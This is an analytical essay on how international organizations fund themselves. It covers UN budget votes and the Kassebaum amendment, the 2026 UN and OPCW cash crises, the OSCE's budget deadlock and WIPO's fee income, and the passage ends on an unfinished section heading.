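According to the United Nations' own legal history of the Charter, the last unanimous budget vote of the early years was in December 1946. The Assembly passed the 1948 budget by 37 votes to none, with 10 abstentions. In 1970 the vote was 97 to 10, with 7 abstentions. Many former colonies had joined by then, and the large contributors had "very little chance to have their views prevail" in a vote.

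The Heritage Foundation's *The Legal Case for Cutting U.S. Funding for the United Nations* (1986), a paper from a conservative American research institute, reports that fifteen of the 159 members paid close to 80% of the budget, while 80 members together paid less than 1%. Passing a budget required a two-thirds majority, or 106 votes if every member voted. With full turnout, those 80 members could not pass a budget alone, and the fifteen needed 39 more votes to block one.

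The same paper put the growth of the regular budget between 1972 and 1982 at over 700%, from about $220 million to $1.5 billion. This is misleading because the UN switched from one-year to two-year budgets in 1974, so the later figure almost certainly covers two years. Yearly spending rose to about 3.4 times its 1972 level, in a decade of high inflation.

### The Kassebaum amendment

Congress responded in August 1985 with section 143 of the *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1986 and 1987* (1985). The section became known as the Kassebaum amendment after its Senate sponsor, Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas. From fiscal year 1987 the United States, whose share was 25%, would pay no more than 20% of the budget of the UN or any of its specialized agencies. It would resume full payment only if each member's votes on "matters of budgetary consequence" were "proportionate to the contribution"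 that member made.

The UN's budget was then about $840 million a year, so five percentage points came to $42 million. The Heritage Foundation gave a higher figure of $79 million for the amount withheld, probably because the amendment also covered the agencies.

Weighted voting would have overturned Article 18 of the Charter, which gives each member one vote. American officials soon hinted that they would accept less. Allan Gerson, a deputy assistant attorney general, said in June 1986 that the wording left "a lot to be negotiated". The Heritage Foundation suggested that Congress might settle for consensus in the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee, which includes every member. Deciding by consensus would need only a change of procedure.

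Lawyers and commentators disagreed about whether the United States could withhold the money. The Heritage Foundation argued that the duty to pay had lapsed in practice. The Soviet bloc and France had refused to pay for two peacekeeping operations, even after the World Court advised in 1962 that such expenses were binding, and the Assembly had not taken away their votes. The Los Angeles Times' 1987 editorial *Meeting Our U.N. Obligations* held that the amendment had forced the United States to violate a treaty. The earlier defaults show that states could break the rule without punishment, but not that the rule had lapsed. When the Assembly reaffirmed without a vote in December 1986 that all members must pay "promptly and in full", the United States itself accepted it.

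### The bargain of December 1986

Four months after Congress acted, the Assembly appointed eighteen experts to review the UN's administration. They recommended cutting the number of posts paid from the regular budget by 15% within three years, and the number in the two ranks just below the Secretary-General by 25%. They also criticized member states for taking part in preparing budgets late and only superficially. On 19 December 1986 the Assembly adopted resolution 41/213, which put the recommendations into effect with some conditions and changed the budget process.

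The resolution, reprinted in ECLAC's *Selected Resolutions Concerning the Review of the Efficiency* (1987), has more limited provisions on consensus than its reputation suggests. The Assembly first reaffirmed that the Charter and the Assembly's own rules govern its decisions. It then agreed that the Committee for Programme and Coordination, a smaller body that reviews the UN's programmes, should "continue its existing practice of reaching decisions by consensus". It asked the Fifth Committee only to make "all possible efforts" to reach the "broadest possible agreement" on an early outline of the budget. The UN's Legal Counsel advised that none of this affected Article 18 of the Charter, and the Assembly attached his opinion to the resolution.

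The large contributors gained most from the new timetable. In the year before a budget, the Secretary-General now had to present an outline with a provisional total, the main priorities and a rate of real growth, which could be negative. Members would therefore discuss the total before they saw detailed plans, the reverse of the order Bangladesh's delegate had asked for in 1981.

A second device, the contingency fund, limited what members could add after the budget was complete. The Assembly set the fund at 0.75% of the total, or about $13 million on a two-year budget of $1.7 billion. If new tasks cost more than that, the UN had to take the money from less important work or postpone the tasks. A majority could still approve a new programme, but the UN no longer automatically received extra money for it.

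The majority kept its votes and its power to make the final decision. It also kept peacekeeping and other extraordinary expenses, inflation and exchange-rate losses outside the contingency fund, an exemption that the UN's legal history calls "a big loophole". The Assembly treated the staff cuts as targets to be applied flexibly, so that they would not damage programmes. It expected the large contributors to pay in return for its procedural concessions.

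Kassebaum agreed in 1987 to soften her amendment, and Congress changed it that December. But the Los Angeles Times' *Congress No Longer Hostile, Kassebaum Tells U.N. Leader* reported in October 1988 that the UN had approached bankruptcy in the previous two years, largely because of the amendment. The UN expected a short-term deficit of about $320 million at the end of 1988, not much below the $390 million deficit two years earlier.

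### Did consensus hold the budget down?

The timing of the budget's growth gives a partial answer.

| Budget | Yearly amount | In 2023 prices | Real growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 234 | 1,600 | – |
| 1980–1981 | 671 | 2,360 | About 5% |
| 1986–1987 | 856 | 2,340 | None |
| 2023 | 3,400 | 3,400 | About 1% |

*Millions of dollars; calculated from UN figures, with a rough adjustment for US consumer prices.*

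The budget had stopped growing in real terms before the bargain, when a majority could still outvote the contributors and regularly did. The Geneva Group's pressure for zero real growth, and a Secretary-General who had already adopted a low growth rate, are more likely causes than the resolution. Exchange rates and changes in the UN's accounts make the comparison imprecise, but they cannot easily explain such a large break in the early 1980s. Consensus probably helped keep growth slow afterwards, but it did not freeze the budget the way WHO's Assembly froze dues.

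Congress also gave other members a reason to keep seeking consensus. The United States Code's *Authorization of appropriations; payment of expenses* (2009) records that Congress repealed the Kassebaum amendment in 1991 and replaced it. Congress no longer asked for weighted votes, but under a 1994 law the President could withhold 20% of the US contribution to any UN body that abandoned consensus-based budgeting. The US share was 25%, so this put 5% of the UN's budget at stake, the same proportion as in 1985.

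According to a later volume of the legal history, consensus on financial matters lasted twenty years, with one exception, until it broke down in 2006 over a resolution on the Secretary-General's management reforms. In that volume, the United Nations describes the 1986 agreement as a promise that the committee would work by consensus from then on, but the wording of the 1986 resolution is weaker. The Assembly also voted more often than the volume's account suggests. It adopted the next budget by 146 votes to 1 in December 1987, and it continued to vote on money for the peacekeeping forces in Lebanon and on the Golan Heights. Members seem to have turned a modest request for agreement into a firm convention over the following years.

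Large contributors can also use that convention for purposes other than saving money. In June 2026, China, backed by Russia, tried to cut many human rights posts from the peacekeeping budgets, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). European and other delegations saved most of the posts.

### How earmarked money entered the UN

Earmarking gives a large contributor more control than consensus, which helps it restrain the regular budget but does not let it decide alone where the money goes. *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (2020), which the political scientist Erin Graham co-wrote, treats rules that allow earmarking as a substitute, for wealthy states, for weighted voting. Suppose ten donors each give 10 million to a common fund. If a board with equal votes divides the money, each donor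 has a tenth of the votes on how to spend all 100 million. If each donor names the purpose of its own contribution, it has full control over its 10 million and the board has nothing left to allocate. Donors thus obtained much of the control over voluntary contributions that Congress had demanded over dues.

In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations* (2017), Graham draws on a long history of the UN's economic development institutions to argue that the states with a motive to introduce donor-friendly rules were those that supported the UN and wanted it to do more. A government that refuses to pay higher dues may still pay for a project it has chosen, so supporters of a larger UN could offer donors control in exchange for money. Her conclusion differs from that of earlier studies, which found that wealthy donors used voluntary money to hold down costs and constrain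 organizations.

In *Transforming International Institutions*, Graham argues that these small changes transformed the UN in a way the states that wrote them had not intended. A rule that merely permits earmarking takes nothing from anyone when it passes, so opponents have little reason to fight it. Its effect depends on how much money donors later send through it, which those states cannot control. The common budget still dominates if earmarked gifts stay small, but if they grow for decades while dues stay flat, member states collectively control only a small part of the work. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham calls the outcome an "increasingly bilateral" UN, one that operates more and more through separate deals with individual donors.

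The change is much harder to reverse than it was to make. Graham, in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, explains that donors have built earmarking into their funding practices and use it in place of bilateral aid, which one government gives directly to another. If the UN restricted earmarking, many donors would probably spend the money elsewhere, so she expects any rebalancing to reduce the total that passes through the UN.

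Graham's account is compatible with the earlier studies, because the states that wrote the rules may have had different aims from the donors that later used them. By the time the large contributors pressed for zero growth in dues, the rules already let them give money and control its use. The recent growth of the UN system also fits her argument, because most of the extra revenue was earmarked. But her case study concerns development bodies, and the rules developed differently in other organizations. WHO's 1946 constitution already allowed gifts with conditions, so the freeze on dues explains more there than any later loosening of the rules.

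### Refunds of money that never arrived

An accounting rule about 75 years old also weakened the UN's regular budget. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money against its members' next bills. It calculated the unspent amount from the approved budget, regardless of how much members had paid.

Suppose members A, B and C owe 40, 30 and 30 towards a budget of 100, and A pays nothing. The organization has no reserves, so it spends the 60 it receives and appears to have saved 40. It must credit that 40 to all three members in proportion to their shares. A gets 16 off its next bill despite paying nothing, while B and C get 12 each. If the budget is again 100, B and C now owe only 36 between them, and if A still pays nothing, the organization can spend no more than that. The apparent saving rises to 64, so the next credits will be larger.

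| Year | Credits from the previous year | Cash under the old rule | Cash if only money received counts as unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 64 | 21.6 | 60 |

Cash falls by 40% a year under the old rule, even though B and C pay every bill in full. In practice, cash falls more slowly because the UN has some reserves, credits take time to reach members, and most late payers eventually pay something.

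The rule that surpluses be returned to members works well when every member pays. Any surplus is then money that members have paid in, and returning it stops the secretariat from building up funds that the Assembly has not approved. Congress valued this protection enough to pass a 2002 law requiring American diplomats to keep insisting on such refunds. However, the law refers to contributions in excess of spending, which does not easily cover contributions that were never paid.

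The Assembly had known about the problem for four decades. The UN General Assembly's *Financial emergency of the United Nations* (1986) records that the Assembly suspended the return of surpluses from the 1984–1985 budget. It did the same for the 1986–1987 budget, after the Secretary-General told it that the savings from that budget were "more illusory than real" because the UN had no money to give back. Both times the Assembly made an exception without changing the rule.

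### The cash crisis of 2026

Members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, about 45% of the 2026 budget. In January, Secretary-General António Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse" and said cash could run out by July. The Assembly had already cut the 2026 budget by 7%, to $3.45 billion. The UN eliminated more than 3,000 posts, about 21% of its workforce, according to The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease ‘Kafkaesque’ cash crisis* (2026).

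Guterres asked members to stop the refunds, and the Fifth Committee took up the request in March. *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session* (United Nations, 2026) reports that Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, warned of a "downward liquidity spiral". China replied that the root cause was the largest contributor's arrears, which ending the refunds would not remove. After five weeks the committee postponed the question to its next session. China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, blamed late documents, according to *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (United Nations, 2026).

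On 30 June the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) quotes the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, as saying that the old rule would have taken about $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, roughly an eighth of a year's spending, and another $900 million from peacekeeping that July. Xinhua gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date, which fits the peacekeeping budget but is too late to prevent the January refund that Ramanathan expected to avoid.

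Accounts also differ on whether the UN must return money that arrives too late to spend. Human Rights Watch writes that the UN will still return whatever it receives and does not use. Ramanathan described a narrower duty, under which the UN would first determine how much of the underspending was due to a lack of cash. The difference matters because China usually pays in full but late in the year. If the UN has to return such payments, a contributor could still disrupt its work just by paying late.

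States that pay on time have some reason to dislike the reform. In the example, B and C would keep paying 60 for a programme 40% smaller than the one they approved, and would no longer get anything back. They would at least keep the organization running, but the reform would give A no stronger incentive to pay.

Ramanathan said that the change "prevents a (plane) crash" but does not solve the underlying problem. In early July the UN had collected only 56% of the year's dues and had enough cash until the end of August. It cannot borrow commercially, and salaries account for about 70% of its spending. Ramanathan planned to keep September's meeting of world leaders going by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

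The large contributors then paid just in time. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported the plan, citing a congressional document, and the money arrived in September. China paid $641.4 million that month. Together with about $160 million from earlier in the year, the US payment exceeded the American bill for 2026 of $767 million by only some $118 million, so it paid off little of the debt from previous years.

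By October, unpaid dues to the regular budget had fallen to $1.46 billion from $1.87 billion a year earlier. India told the Fifth Committee that one member owed more than 90% of the total, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Unpaid peacekeeping dues, however, rose from $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion.

allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reports that Guterres has proposed cutting the 2027 budget by a further 1.2%. He told the Fifth Committee that "efficiency alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation". A smaller budget lowers every member's bill, but it does not oblige the United States to pay what it already owes.

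## Three security bodies that budget by consensus or by vote

UN members usually seek consensus on the budget, but they know they can vote. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) decide by consensus and do not vote, so a single government can block a decision. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can outvote an objector after a day's delay, and they have done so on the budget. Russia and the United States belong to all three bodies, so the absence of either power cannot explain the differences between the bodies.

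### The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its drafters did not create an inspectorate or a permanent organization. In 2006 the parties set up an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva with three staff. The unit prepares meetings for more than 180 member states, advises them on carrying out the treaty and collects the reports they exchange about their laboratories.

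At the 2011 review conference, several governments wanted a larger unit, but others objected to the cost, so the parties gave the unit extra duties but no extra staff. At the next review conference, in 2016, the parties could not agree on a substantial programme of work for the following years, and many delegations blamed Iran. In December 2022, the parties agreed to add one post.

The unit grew from three people to four in sixteen years. One or two more salaries, shared among so many states, can hardly have burdened any of them. But under consensus even a minor objection can block an increase, and a government may withhold its agreement on staff to gain something on another subject. The parties did not vote on the unit's size, so there is no record of how many would have supported a larger one.

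The 2022 conference also created a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments, and the Convention's institutional and financial arrangements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that by the group's August 2026 session, only five days of negotiation remained before it had to finish its report for the 2027 review conference. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, urged delegations to look for practical compromises.

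Delegations made progress in August on a proposed mechanism for reviewing advances in science and technology, including on how often it would report. They remained far apart on transfer controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help someone build a weapon. NTI doubts that the delegations made enough progress to finish on schedule. It also warns that new mechanisms will matter only if the parties provide the resources to use them. An agreement in 2027 could therefore give the unit new duties without enough staff, as happened in 2011.

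### What the OSCE may spend without a budget

The OSCE grew out of Cold War negotiations between East and West. It monitors elections, runs field missions in the Balkans and Central Asia, and hosts talks on European security. It has no founding treaty, and its 57 participating states are bound by political commitments. The Permanent Council, where their ambassadors meet in Vienna, approves the budget by consensus.

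Under the OSCE's *Financial Regulations* (1996), which the Council has revised several times, the Secretary General proposes a budget by 1 October and the Council should approve it by 20 December. If it does not, Regulation 3.04 allows the organization to spend up to 25% of the previous budget by 31 March, and after that up to one-twelfth of it each month until the Council adopts a new budget.

The last budget before the deadlock was €138.2 million. A quarter of this, about €34.6 million, covers three months, and one-twelfth, about €11.5 million, covers each of the other nine. These add up to the full €138.2 million, so a year without a budget becomes a year of zero nominal growth. A state that wants to freeze the budget in nominal terms can do so by withholding its agreement, without having to propose the freeze or persuade others to accept it.

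The OSCE operated under this rule from 1 January 2022 until 19 March 2026, just over four years and two months. The organization calls this a "five-year stalemate" in its press release (OSCE (2026)), counting from the last approved budget. The Council adopted that budget very late, in August 2021, and according to the OSCE's *Annual Report*, the delay "severely" hampered the organization's activities. Between January 2021 and March 2026, the OSCE had an approved budget for the current year for only about four and a half months.

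Several states caused the deadlock, for different reasons. *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Russia objected mainly to the work of the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights, which observes elections. Armenia and Azerbaijan used their vetoes in disputes over the OSCE's role in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict. None of these disputes was about whether the OSCE spent too much overall. Under a consensus rule, any state can block the whole budget to gain leverage in a dispute over a small part of it.

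### The cost of four years on the fallback rule

Consumer prices in the euro area rose by almost 20% between 2021 and 2025, so the OSCE's frozen budget of €138.2 million bought roughly 16% less by the end of that period. This estimate is approximate because many OSCE staff work outside the euro area.

The freeze also made it harder to move money to where the OSCE needed it. The Permanent Council must authorize transfers between the separate funds for the secretariat, the institutions and each field mission. It must also authorize transfers between main programmes, and any that exceed 10% of a subprogramme in total. States that could not agree on a budget therefore had to agree on each of these transfers.

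In October 2025, for example, the OSCE secretariat needed extra money for interpreters, computer services and other running costs. The *2025 Additional and Revised Provisional Expenditure Authorization for the Secretariat* (2025) allowed it to use €2,028,500 of the previous year's cash surplus. The largest part, €835,000, went to conference and language services. EU governments accepted this decision as necessary but said surpluses should normally go back to the participating states. Canada called the "piecemeal approach" bad financial management and asked states to agree on a proper budget. The Council had also not yet accepted the accounts for 2022, 2023 or 2024.

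Late payment made matters worse. According to Ukraine's mission in Vienna, Russia owed the OSCE almost €22 million at the end of 2025, about 16% of a year's budget. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but if the figure is right, Russia kept its veto over the budget while leaving much of its share unpaid.

Still, the fallback rule kept any single state from forcing a budget cut. Suppose an organization has a budget of 100, and one state insists on cutting it to 90. If the organization had to close whenever members failed to agree, that state could threaten to shut it down and would probably get most of the cut. Under the OSCE's rule, the state can only hold the budget at 100. The money for election observation therefore shrank slowly in real terms through inflation, not directly through Russia's veto, and inflation affected programmes Russia liked as much as those it disliked.

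### The budgets of 2026 and 2027

The United States broke the deadlock by threatening to leave. In 2025 it demanded cuts of more than 10% and a return to the OSCE's "core functions", according to *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years*, a Reuters report in The Star (2026). The United States also criticized the monitoring of elections in countries where votes are not fully free or fair. The threat to leave gave the other states much more reason to compromise than a veto would have, because a veto would only have kept spending at €138.2 million, while the OSCE would have lost one of its main contributors if the United States had withdrawn.

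The OSCE's Council approved €123,081,500 for 2026, 10.9% below the 2021 budget. Adjusted for inflation up to 2025, this is worth about a quarter less than the 2021 budget. More than 100 of about 2,000 staff had to leave. The decision, in *1558th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2026), set aside up to €2.9 million from a cash surplus for one-off transition costs.

States largely spread the cuts across the organization. The Italian Delegation to the OSCE's *OSCE 2026 unified budget approved* (2026) lists cuts of 9.1% for most of the secretariat, 8.1% for the autonomous institutions, and 8–9% for the missions in the Balkans, Moldova and Central Asia. These are all smaller than the overall cut, so the parts of the budget it omits must have lost more. The election programme's budget fell 7.6%, from €6.5 million to €6.0 million. Washington got the total it wanted without an especially large cut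 to the work it had criticized.

Nearly equal cuts are easier to agree on because no state has to accept that a programme it values will be singled out, but they are a poor way to set priorities. Defenders of tight budgets want organizations to drop their least useful work, which is very difficult when all 57 governments must agree.

The United Kingdom argued that the OSCE's 2027 budget should rise with inflation, while other states called for zero nominal growth. In the British foreign ministry (FCDO) statement *Presentation of the 2027 Unified Budget Proposal*, the UK warned that another cut in real terms could fall on the missions and election observers that states should protect. On 27 November 2026 the Council instead adopted a budget of €123.2 million, only 0.1% more than the year before. *OSZE-Staaten einigen sich auf Budget für 2027*, from the Swiss site cash.ch, reports that the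 compromise included a temporary pay freeze. Russia joined the compromise after the drafters held the institutions it least favoured to their 2026 spending, according to TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026), which cites Russia's representative.

The OSCE has no comparable fallback rule for choosing its chair, a role that a different state usually takes each year. By 3 December 2026 the participating states had two new budgets but no agreed chair for 2027. Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister of Switzerland, which held the post, warned that the organization would be "paralyzed" without one, according to Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026). But he saw the two budgets as proof that an institution can work despite disagreement. A fallback rule helps by giving states more time to agree.

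### How the OPCW can outvote an objector

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its parties to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. It also established the OPCW to inspect them. Under Article VIII, the Conference of the States Parties, where each member has one vote, should decide matters of substance, including the budget, by consensus as far as possible. If members cannot reach consensus, the chair must postpone the vote for 24 hours and use the time to look for an agreement. If they still cannot agree, a two-thirds majority of members present and voting decides.

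The OPCW has 193 members, as many as the UN, so a proposal needs the same 129 votes if every member votes. Abstentions do not count, so the threshold is often much lower in practice. A single objector cannot veto a decision but can delay it by a day, which gives it time to negotiate.

Members used this rule in 2018 to give the OPCW a task that Russia strongly opposed. A joint team of the OPCW and the UN had identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its mandate came from the UN Security Council, where Russia vetoed an extension in 2017. The OPCW could still establish whether an attack had taken place but no longer had a mandate to name the attacker. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference, held at Britain's request, gave it that mandate by 82 votes to 24.

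Russia argued that this exceeded the Convention and intruded on the Security Council's powers. Russia and its allies then opposed the budgets that paid for the new work, but they lost those votes too.

| Decision | For | Against | Votes needed | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task of naming attackers, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 71 | 77% |
| Budget for 2019, November 2018 | 99 | 27 | 84 | 79% |
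| Budget for 2020, November 2019 | 106 | 19 | 84 | 85% |

*The last two columns leave out abstentions.*

The 82 votes in June came from 42% of the OPCW's members. If the treaty had required two-thirds of all members instead of two-thirds of those voting, the proposal would have fallen 47 votes short. Many governments that did not want to take sides between Russia and the Western states could abstain without stopping the decision. Under consensus, they could also have stayed silent, but the opponents' objections would have blocked the decision.

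The majority relied on more than dues to pay for the new task. C&EN's *Effort to eliminate chemical weapons gets budget amid difficult talks* (2018), a chemistry news magazine report, says that the 2019 budget of just under €70 million included funding for the Syria attribution team, and that voluntary contributions would also help fund the team. A majority can approve a task and still leave part of the bill to interested governments, as WHO's members often do.

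Members also kept seeking consensus on matters they could leave undecided. They held a review conference straight after the conference that passed the 2019 budget. It ended without an agreed report, so the OPCW published one from the chair. Members still agreed on the 2023 budget at the end of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also relaxed the rule that normally limits staff to seven years of service, which had forced the OPCW to let experienced people go. Russia's delegate even accepted some disputed wording in the meeting's report, according to C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022). The possibility of a vote may have encouraged such compromises, because an objector that expects to be outvoted gains little by holding out.

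### The OPCW's cash crisis of November 2026

The OPCW's voting rule did not protect it from unpaid dues. In *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters that the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that the organization was in a "precarious situation". A quarter of the year's €83 million budget was missing. In an email to staff a few days earlier, she had blamed the "largest payer", which had not paid its 2026 dues in full. She did not name the United States, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had not paid everything it owed.

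Greg Koblentz, an American expert on biological and chemical weapons, said that US dues were €17 million and that the country had paid only 20% of them by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If the United States paid nothing more before the meeting, it still owed about €13.6 million, roughly two-thirds of the shortfall of about €20 million. Other members must then have owed the remaining several million euros.

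The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, which was nearly 10% of its annual budget, or about five weeks of spending. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed a reserve that is slightly smaller in proportion to its budget. The OPCW's experience suggests that a reserve of this size cannot cover a large contributor's failure to pay most of its dues.

Dallafior asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December so they could review their plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The pause included deployments to Syria and training partly funded by voluntary contributions. It came as inspectors and the new Syrian authorities were preparing for the expensive work of destroying large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, which they had found since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

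Other governments gave some money, but not enough to fill the gap. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) reports that Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November. Together these gifts covered less than 9% of the shortfall, and both were earmarked for specific purposes such as Syria and training. The site gives a higher figure for the American debt than Reuters' account implies, so its details need some caution. In any case, money earmarked for a Syrian mission would be of limited use if the OPCW could not afford the staff, security and travel needed to support it.

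The American non-payment does not appear to be retaliation for losing a vote, since the United States had supported the OPCW's work. It was one of the 57 members that called in 2018 for a stronger OPCW, and its delegates told the 2022 conference that the destruction of the American stockpile was on course. Stricker's October column had already warned that Washington was limiting money for two leading nonproliferation agencies, and the OPCW may well be one of them.

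### How much the voting rule explains

The OPCW is larger than the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit mainly because of what the two treaties required. The chemical treaty required inspections and the supervised destruction of stockpiles, so its drafters had to create a sizeable organization. The biological treaty required neither, and in 2001, before the support unit existed, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification. Voting rules explain little of the difference. If the parties could have enlarged the unit by a two-thirds vote in 2011, it might now have five or six staff. That would have been a real improvement for those who depend on it, but the unit would still be far smaller than an inspectorate.

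There is better evidence that the decision rule affects whether an organization can take on a disputed task. Russia opposed much the same work, the naming of attackers, in both the Security Council and the OPCW. It blocked the work in the Security Council, where it had a veto, but failed to do so a few months later in the OPCW, where it had none. The comparison is imperfect because the attempted murder of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018 had increased support for action. But greater support in the Security Council would not have overcome a Russian veto.

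A two-thirds voting rule would probably also have shortened the OSCE's deadlock. In October 2025, the 27 EU members and ten other countries called for the swift adoption of the 2025 budget that Finland, then in the chair, had proposed. Even if all 57 OSCE states had voted, these 37 would have needed only one more vote to reach two-thirds. Canada had also called for an agreed budget, though it did not endorse Finland's proposal specifically.

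If outvoted, Russia could have stopped paying altogether or left, and some states in the majority might have opposed a vote for that reason. The OSCE could probably have absorbed the financial loss, because EU members provide almost 60% of its budget. But without Russia, it would lose much of its purpose as a forum for European security. The problem is milder for the OPCW, because its inspectors can continue to work in other countries even if one member is angry.

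Two-thirds voting would not have stopped the US from demanding a smaller OSCE budget either. Its influence came from its threat to leave, which would have been just as strong if the other states could have outvoted it. They might have voted to keep the budget at €138 million and then had to cover the missing US share themselves.

OPCW members can increase the budget by a two-thirds vote, but this has done little to make it grow. The budget rose by about 19% between 2019 and 2026, while euro-area prices had risen by more than 20% by 2025. It has therefore probably shrunk slightly in real terms, despite the extra work of identifying attackers and searching for weapons in Syria. A majority that can add a task may still be unwilling to pay more for it. WHO and the IAEA can also increase their budgets by a two-thirds vote, but large contributors have restrained both budgets for decades.

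The voting rule therefore explains much of the difference in what Russia could block, but little of the difference in funding. In the last week of November 2026, the OSCE's 57 states agreed on a budget three weeks before their deadline, while the OPCW prepared to pause its operations because members had not paid for a budget already in force.

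## Three organizations whose formulas allow for growth

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have formulas linked to patent filings, merchant shipping and the world economy respectively. Income from customers, or dues tied to a growing industry, might help an organization avoid both the unpaid dues that troubled the OPCW and arguments over the total, though only WIPO's income rises without a vote.

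### WIPO's income from fees

WIPO runs international registration systems for patents, trademarks and industrial designs. A company that wants a patent in many countries can begin by filing a single application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty and paying WIPO a fee. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* forecasts income of 945.0 million Swiss francs over two years, 96% of it from fees. Patent applications alone account for 76%.

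This income has grown steadily. In 2017 Francis Gurry, then WIPO's Director General, forecast 826.2 million francs for 2018–2019, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2017), a specialist news service. It was the first forecast above 800 million and was 10.4% higher than the forecast for 2016–2017, which implies about 748 million for that earlier period. The forecast for 2026–2027 is 26% above the 2016–2017 figure, or about 2.4% a year on average. Swiss inflation was low for most of the decade, so much of this growth was real. Gurry said that WIPO had not raised its fees for four budget periods, so the earlier growth probably came mainly from additional filings.

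Members' dues to WIPO are 35.2 million francs for 2026–2027, the same as in the previous budget and less than 4% of income. Each state belongs to a class that pays a set number of units, and a unit is 45,579 francs. The United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom pay 25 units each, or about 1.14 million francs a year. The least developed countries pay one thirty-second of a unit, or 1,424 francs. According to Intellectual Property Watch, WIPO proposed in July 2017 to cut governments' dues by 10%.

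A government therefore gains little power over WIPO by paying late. If the United States withheld its dues for a year, WIPO would lose about 0.24% of its annual income. The United States could do far more damage by leaving the patent system, but its own companies would then lose a service they pay to use.

### Why WIPO's spending grows more slowly

Members still decide how much WIPO may spend, but they have agreed in advance to some adjustments for workload. Under a formula adopted in 2007, the budget can rise by 341,870 francs for every 1,000 patent applications above the forecast. The 2026–2027 figures imply that 1,000 applications bring in about 1.28 million francs in fees on average. WIPO could spend roughly 27% of this immediately, and the rest would go into its surplus until members decided how to use it. Similar formulas apply to trademarks and designs.

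Members have often preferred a surplus to higher spending. When WIPO expected its income to rise by 10.4% for 2018–2019, it planned to spend only 2.7% more, partly because some governments had complained about its spending. For 2026–2027, it plans to spend 3.2% more than in the previous budget and add no permanent posts. Fees thus remove the limit on income, but members can still choose to limit spending.

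Fee income can also fall. WIPO's latest budget assumes 560,100 patent applications over two years, 5.1% fewer than the previous budget did, and 2.8% less total income. Processing fewer applications costs less, which offsets part of the loss. But WIPO's work for poorer countries depends on the same income, and its costs do not fall when companies file fewer applications.

### The risk of serving those who pay

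An organization that depends on patent fees has a reason to encourage patenting and to put its customers first. It may therefore neglect countries that file few patents, or give them advice that mainly suits foreign patent holders.

WIPO's budget offers some evidence that it does not neglect work that brings in little money. WIPO classes 207.0 million francs, or 23.4% of planned spending, as development expenditure, up from 21.4% in the previous budget. That is almost six times what all members pay in dues, so companies that file patents are in effect financing aid that governments have not funded. WIPO also subsidizes its less popular services. It expects the Lisbon System, which protects product names tied to a place of origin, to earn 250,000 francs in fees, but plans to spend about 1.4 million on promotion alone.

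It is harder to judge from a budget whether the advice is suitable. Much of the development money goes to teaching governments and small firms to use intellectual property, which may help them but also creates future customers for WIPO. Some members have tried to monitor this relationship. In 2017, for example, they asked the secretariat to share the feedback it was collecting from users of the patent system. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* says that China, Brazil and Canada have more recently asked for detailed reports on how WIPO moves money within and between its departments.

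Governments have kept control of WIPO's stated aims. In the talks on the 2026–2027 budget, the United States wanted to remove all references to the UN's development goals and limit WIPO strictly to intellectual property. Most countries wanted to keep the references, and did. At WHO or the UN, a state in the American position could have backed its demand by threatening to withhold a fifth of the dues. But disputes over budget wording are weak evidence of whether the secretariat favours its customers in its everyday work.

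WIPO can charge fees because applicants choose to buy its services. The user fees proposed for the IAEA would have had to be compulsory, since few states would willingly pay for their own inspections.

### How the IMO divides its costs

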